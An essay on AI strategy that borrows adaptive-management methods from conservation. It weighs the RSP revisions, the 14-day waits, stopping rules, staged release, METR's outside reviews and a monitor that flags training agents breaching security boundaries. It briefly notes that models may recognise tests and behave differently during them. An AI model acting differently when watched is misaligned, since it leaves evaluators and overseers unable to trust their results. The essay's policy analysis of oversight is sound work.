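A safe project that is certain to gain 0.5 is better than doing nothing, but it is not better than the action that gains 10 or loses 12, because that action's expected value is 3.4 at the top of its range. Anyone who recommends the safe project or inaction over that action needs another reason, such as a duty to avoid causing harm, a dislike of risk, or a better use for the money.

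## Which conservation procedures would work for AI strategy?

People who suspend judgement about the far future can still find out what an action does over the next few months or years. Conservation managers have spent decades developing procedures for this. The procedures work best when managers can treat some sites and leave others alone, get results quickly, agree on what to count and undo their mistakes. It also helps if one agency is in charge and nothing in the system anticipates the manager's actions and adjusts to them. Most of these conditions hold for changing how a model learns, but almost none hold for founding a company.

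### Which AI actions resemble a field trial?

The table compares five kinds of AI action with those conditions. The ratings are judgements, not results from a study.

| Action | Comparison group | Time to results | Agreed measure | Who may react | Can people undo it? | One manager? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | Yes, on many small models | Days to months | Partly | The model, rivals | Until someone publishes it | Yes |
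| Safety test | Yes | Hours to weeks | Partly | The model | Yes, if it stays isolated | Yes |
| Deployment rule | Yes, across groups of users | Days to months | Partly | Attackers, customers | Mostly | Yes |
| Founding a laboratory | No | Years | No | Rivals, investors | Rarely | At first |
| Shaping state policy | Seldom | Years | No | Companies, voters, other states | Slowly | No |

Engineers can train twenty small models with a new method and twenty without it, which is more replication than most conservation managers get. But newer Claude models often seem to recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does may behave differently during the test.

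A well-run trial can also measure the wrong outcome. If OpenAI had run a perfect experiment on RLHF in 2019, it would have shown that people preferred the answers of models trained this way, but nothing about ChatGPT, the investment that followed or the new competitors. The badger trial found harm outside the culled areas because scientists also counted outbreaks there. With a training method, nobody knows in advance where to look for indirect effects.

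The effects of a state AI law can be hard to measure by comparing American states with and without it, because a company that trains one model for the whole country may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. The law would then also affect states that didn't pass it, so they wouldn't show what would have happened without it.

Some writers on AI policy already use related ideas. Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim argued in 2024 that the rules for generative AI should keep changing along with the technology, and they listed weak oversight and capture by industry among the risks of this approach. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This is reasoning under deep uncertainty,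 because it considers how a policy would perform if its main assumption were false. Both works give advice about making policy, but neither tests one.

### Write down what each side expects

The easiest procedure is for people who disagree to record their predictions before anyone acts, along with an observation that would favour one side's prediction over the other's. This requires no control over the industry, so even people founding a laboratory or lobbying for a law could do it.

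The dispute about whether AI can soon automate AI research is close to a real example. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Their view of a growing gap will lose support if reviewers accept papers by later agents, and gain support if reviewers keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise.

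People could do the same for Anthropic's six-week training delay. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. His critics expect rivals to use any delay to catch up.

Suppose the two views start equally likely. The chance that a rival will adopt a similar delay within three months is 60% under the first view and 20% under the second. The probability of the first view then rises to three-quarters if a rival does so and falls to one-third if none does. These figures are invented, and the proposal is extrapolated from adaptive management.

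The two sides would have to define "a similar delay" carefully. OpenAI had already slowed its training in August 2026, for reasons of its own, so another delay there might have nothing to do with Anthropic. A rival adopting the same security standard and citing Anthropic's example would be better evidence.

The main weakness is that the evidence may come too late or remain ambiguous. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows what the company told investors about this threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

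METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined the data up to mid-July. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the threshold of 2. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So even with a numerical threshold and access to the data, well-informed people could not say whether the company had crossed it.

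### A 14-day experiment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. It called this an experiment. The passage quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives no outcome to measure, no comparison group and no date for judging the result. The plan it describes is a pilot by the standards of adaptive management. A pilot can show whether staff are able to follow a rule but not whether the rule helps.

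Neither Häggström nor Lifland expects the wait itself to change much. Häggström assumes six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control of them, and no progress during each 14-day wait. The waits then total 84 days, which he considers woefully inadequate. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's keeping to the rule while AI was speeding up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

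An effect of two weeks is far too small to detect in events whose dates are uncertain by years, so a useful trial would have to measure something closer to the wait. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports some candidates: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

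With only a few new frontier models a year, Anthropic couldn't learn much by varying the wait from one model to the next. It could instead stagger access within the company, giving the new model to some randomly chosen research teams after 14 days and to others after 42, and evaluators would compare their progress. This too is an extrapolation from conservation practice. Because teams share code, those still waiting would benefit from the work of those with the model, so the comparison would understate the effect of earlier access.

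The wait may also help staff find faults before a model starts to influence its successors. To test this, Anthropic should count the serious problems that staff discover during the 14 days and that would have changed how they used the model. If one new model in ten has such a fault and two weeks of inspection catches half of these faults, an experiment with ten models would have only a 40% chance of finding any, so finding none would be weak evidence against waiting.

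Anthropic's wording also leaves a gap, because it forbids research "aimed at" improving capabilities. RLHF was aimed at alignment but improved capabilities anyway, and under this rule staff could have used a new model to develop RLHF on the first day.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another form of starting small. The company said it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it ran smaller ones. It wanted more evidence of alignment and working safeguards before going further. The smaller runs limit the damage from a mistake, but they will not reveal a fault that appears only in more capable models.

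### Rules for stopping

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was the first company policy to set conditions for stopping AI development. It listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

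OpenAI had said it would release no model above medium risk, but it changed its rules in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a "High" capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a "Critical" capability model needs safeguards even during development. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

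Anthropic went further in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund describe these changes:

| Topic | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied pause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
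| AI that automates research | A case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue published, non-binding goals |
| What rivals do | Start high, and lower the standard if rivals do less | Start lower, and raise it if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months |

The safeguards already in place stayed. By 8 July, the company had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

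Anthropic gave two main reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful developers might take the lead. Under the old rules, it also had a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The second problem applies to stopping rules in general. People who would lose by stopping have an incentive to misread the evidence when they also judge whether they must stop.

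In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first too, especially to the loss of the commitment to pause. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and noted that the old policy had an escape clause for when rivals did less. They say the revision's net effect could be positive or negative, depending on how Anthropic carries it out and whether others use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

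Companies have nevertheless stopped work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Many other tasks stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to be rated Critical.

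The threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did, though its effect is hard to separate from the shock of the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also announced it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023. New risks are a good reason for new rules, but a company that rewrites its limits just as its models reach them should explain why any weaker limit is still safe.

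OpenAI's most convincing stopping rule is narrow. A system monitors AI agents during training and sends an urgent alert if one seems to have broken through an important security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies a signal, a deadline and a default of pausing. It is also more credible than a rule that would halt the whole company, because it is much easier to follow.

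A similar rule for the whole frontier would need a measure that several companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would each promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss figures in reply but describes drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable.

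The main weakness of these rules is that whoever writes them can change them. Making them conditional on rivals' behavior adds another problem, because two companies that each promise to stop unless the other continues may each cite the other and carry on. Legislation could fix this, and laws in California, New York and the European Union already build on company frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet such laws. Anyone who wants a stopping rule to hold should work more on who enforces it than on its wording.

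### Keeping a way back

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this point about misuse, arguing that people will probably notice small-scale harm before large-scale harm. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so no one can recall every copy.

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce spam and false news. It published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. In August, two computer science graduates released their own replica of the largest version. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release gave people some time to look for harm, but only until someone else could replicate the model.

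Small stages also miss rare harms. If a model causes serious harm to one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and one with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance. A company that expects to serve hundreds of millions of people should therefore not be much reassured if a trial with a few thousand finds no serious harm.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo everything it did. Stolen passwords remain exposed, and rivals still know that the product is possible. Staged release doesn't protect against what a model does inside the company before release, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened. Reversible release can also have drawbacks, because companies that keep all their models on their own servers keep more power over everyone else.

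In AI policy, some people similarly want to build the means to slow AI development without committing anyone to use them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) divides the argument of the July 2026 employees' letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" it is a good response. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify restraint.

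Karnofsky objects that giving a government an option is not neutral, which exposes a limit of quasi-option value. Having an option shouldn't make people's own choices worse, because they can decline to use it, but they can't make someone else decline. Suppose a power to halt AI development gains 10 if a government uses it well and loses 12 if it uses it badly. With a 30% chance of good use and a 20% chance of bad use, the power's expected value is +0.6. If the chance of bad use is also 30%, the expected value is −0.6.

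Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor. Still, he thinks giving the government this power would be better than leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Anyone designing such a power could follow IUCN, which asks for exit strategies, by making the power expire unless legislators renew it. Expiry would not help if a government had already used the power to do something irreversible.

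### Letting outsiders look

Companies have begun to let outsiders check their claims about risk. Anthropic shared drafts of a sabotage risk report with METR, including an unredacted one, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

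METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's next report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

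This result is more useful than simple agreement. If safety depends on limited capability, it will disappear as models become more capable, even if their alignment gets no worse. Similarly, before removing cats from an island where few rats had been counted, a manager would want to know whether the cats were keeping rat numbers down.

METR saw evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and this led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published examples suggested. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check its reasoning.

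Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. The history of RLHF makes this reason hard to dismiss, even though it is a convenient one for a company to give. Publishing the evidence might improve public oversight, but it might also help rivals build more powerful AI. A reasonable compromise would be to let several independent groups see all the evidence and then state publicly where they disagree, without revealing the underlying methods.

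OpenAI has taken a step in that direction. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, names four outside groups that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has also set out procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But METR is examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods could affect judgements about two leading developers at once.

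The larger weakness is that monitors can't make anyone act on their findings, as with the Christmas Island pipistrelle. METR can tell the public that a report is inadequate, but the company may continue anyway. An outside review would have more force if the company agreed beforehand to delay a model after certain findings until it had addressed them.

### Actions that help whoever is right

People who disagree about how AI will develop may still agree on how to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off whether the danger comes from criminals, a badly designed product or an AI system that has escaped control.

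Analysts working under deep uncertainty often compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best one available if a given model is true. The payoffs below are invented.

| Action | AI changes society slowly | People misuse AI | People lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI development | −4 | +2 | +10 | 12 |
| Speed up AI adoption | +8 | −6 | −12 | 22 |
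| Build resilience | +3 | +6 | +2 | 8 |

Resilience is best under only one of the three models, but it is never far behind the best option. It has the smallest maximum regret, and its effect is positive under all three models. These results don't depend on how probable each model is.

That result depends on which models are in the table. Suppose someone adds a fourth, in which attackers take over the AI systems that defenders rely on. If slowing development gains 4 in that case and resilience loses 10, resilience has a regret of 14, and slowing down becomes the better option by this rule. Like the mallard programme, the method can't protect against a model that everyone has left out.

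The fourth model is plausible. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can safeguard it. If operators add AI to detect attacks and then can't run the system without it, the system can fail in a new way. Resilience could also backfire if a developer released a risky model sooner because society seemed ready for it. Wei Dai similarly fears that progress on visible safety problems will bring releases forward.

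Money could have a similar effect. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, so it benefits when AI spreads. It might therefore prefer defences that require more AI over ones that require less, though this doesn't make the spending harmful.

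Some kinds of resilience seem much less likely to backfire than others. Backups, spare parts, manual controls and stocks of medical equipment give attackers little to exploit and would also help in floods and power cuts. Tools that search for software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. That suggests starting with backups and other simple measures, much as an island manager might remove rats before cats to make the next step safer. This ordering is an inference and might be wrong in some industries, such as those where attackers already use flaw-finding tools and only equally fast defences can keep up.

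### Who decides?

Good procedures may not help if the least careful person can act for everyone. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each publish the same dangerous discovery, and publishing would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group publishes.

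The opposite problem arises when every group has a veto. If an action would be good and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of groups that must agree.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 65% | Almost 0 |
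| Three must agree | 7% | Almost 0 |
| Six must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0 | 65% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide. They could discuss the question, vote, or act only if a typical member of the group would. In the example, a researcher who waits for two other groups to agree removes most of the risk and gives up almost nothing.

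The gain is much smaller when people make the same mistakes, as AI safety researchers probably often do. If all ten groups rely on the same argument and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of error is 10% under every rule in the table. A researcher would then learn more from someone who rejects the field's usual assumptions than from several like-minded colleagues.

The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to acts that one group can impose on everyone, such as publishing a method or releasing a model's weights. It applies less to a company that stops developing AI, because its rivals can carry on. Häggström supports stopping unilaterally and raising the alarm, and thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. His opponents can reasonably doubt that one company stopping would cause much delay, but they can't object that it forces others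 to slow down.

A joint slowdown has the veto problem instead. Anthropic says it will not adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do the same. If ten developers must all join and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the plan has a 35% chance of starting. If the three leading developers are enough, the chance rises to 73%, but their agreement would have to include some way to respond if a fourth company began to catch up.

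OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared safety standards as a starting point, and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies can propose such limits, but they would be choosing how tightly to restrict their own business. A public authority could overrule a reckless developer and stop a reluctant one from vetoing a slowdown. It would also turn ten chances of error into one, and no other group would be free to act if the authority was wrong about whether a policy helps or harms.
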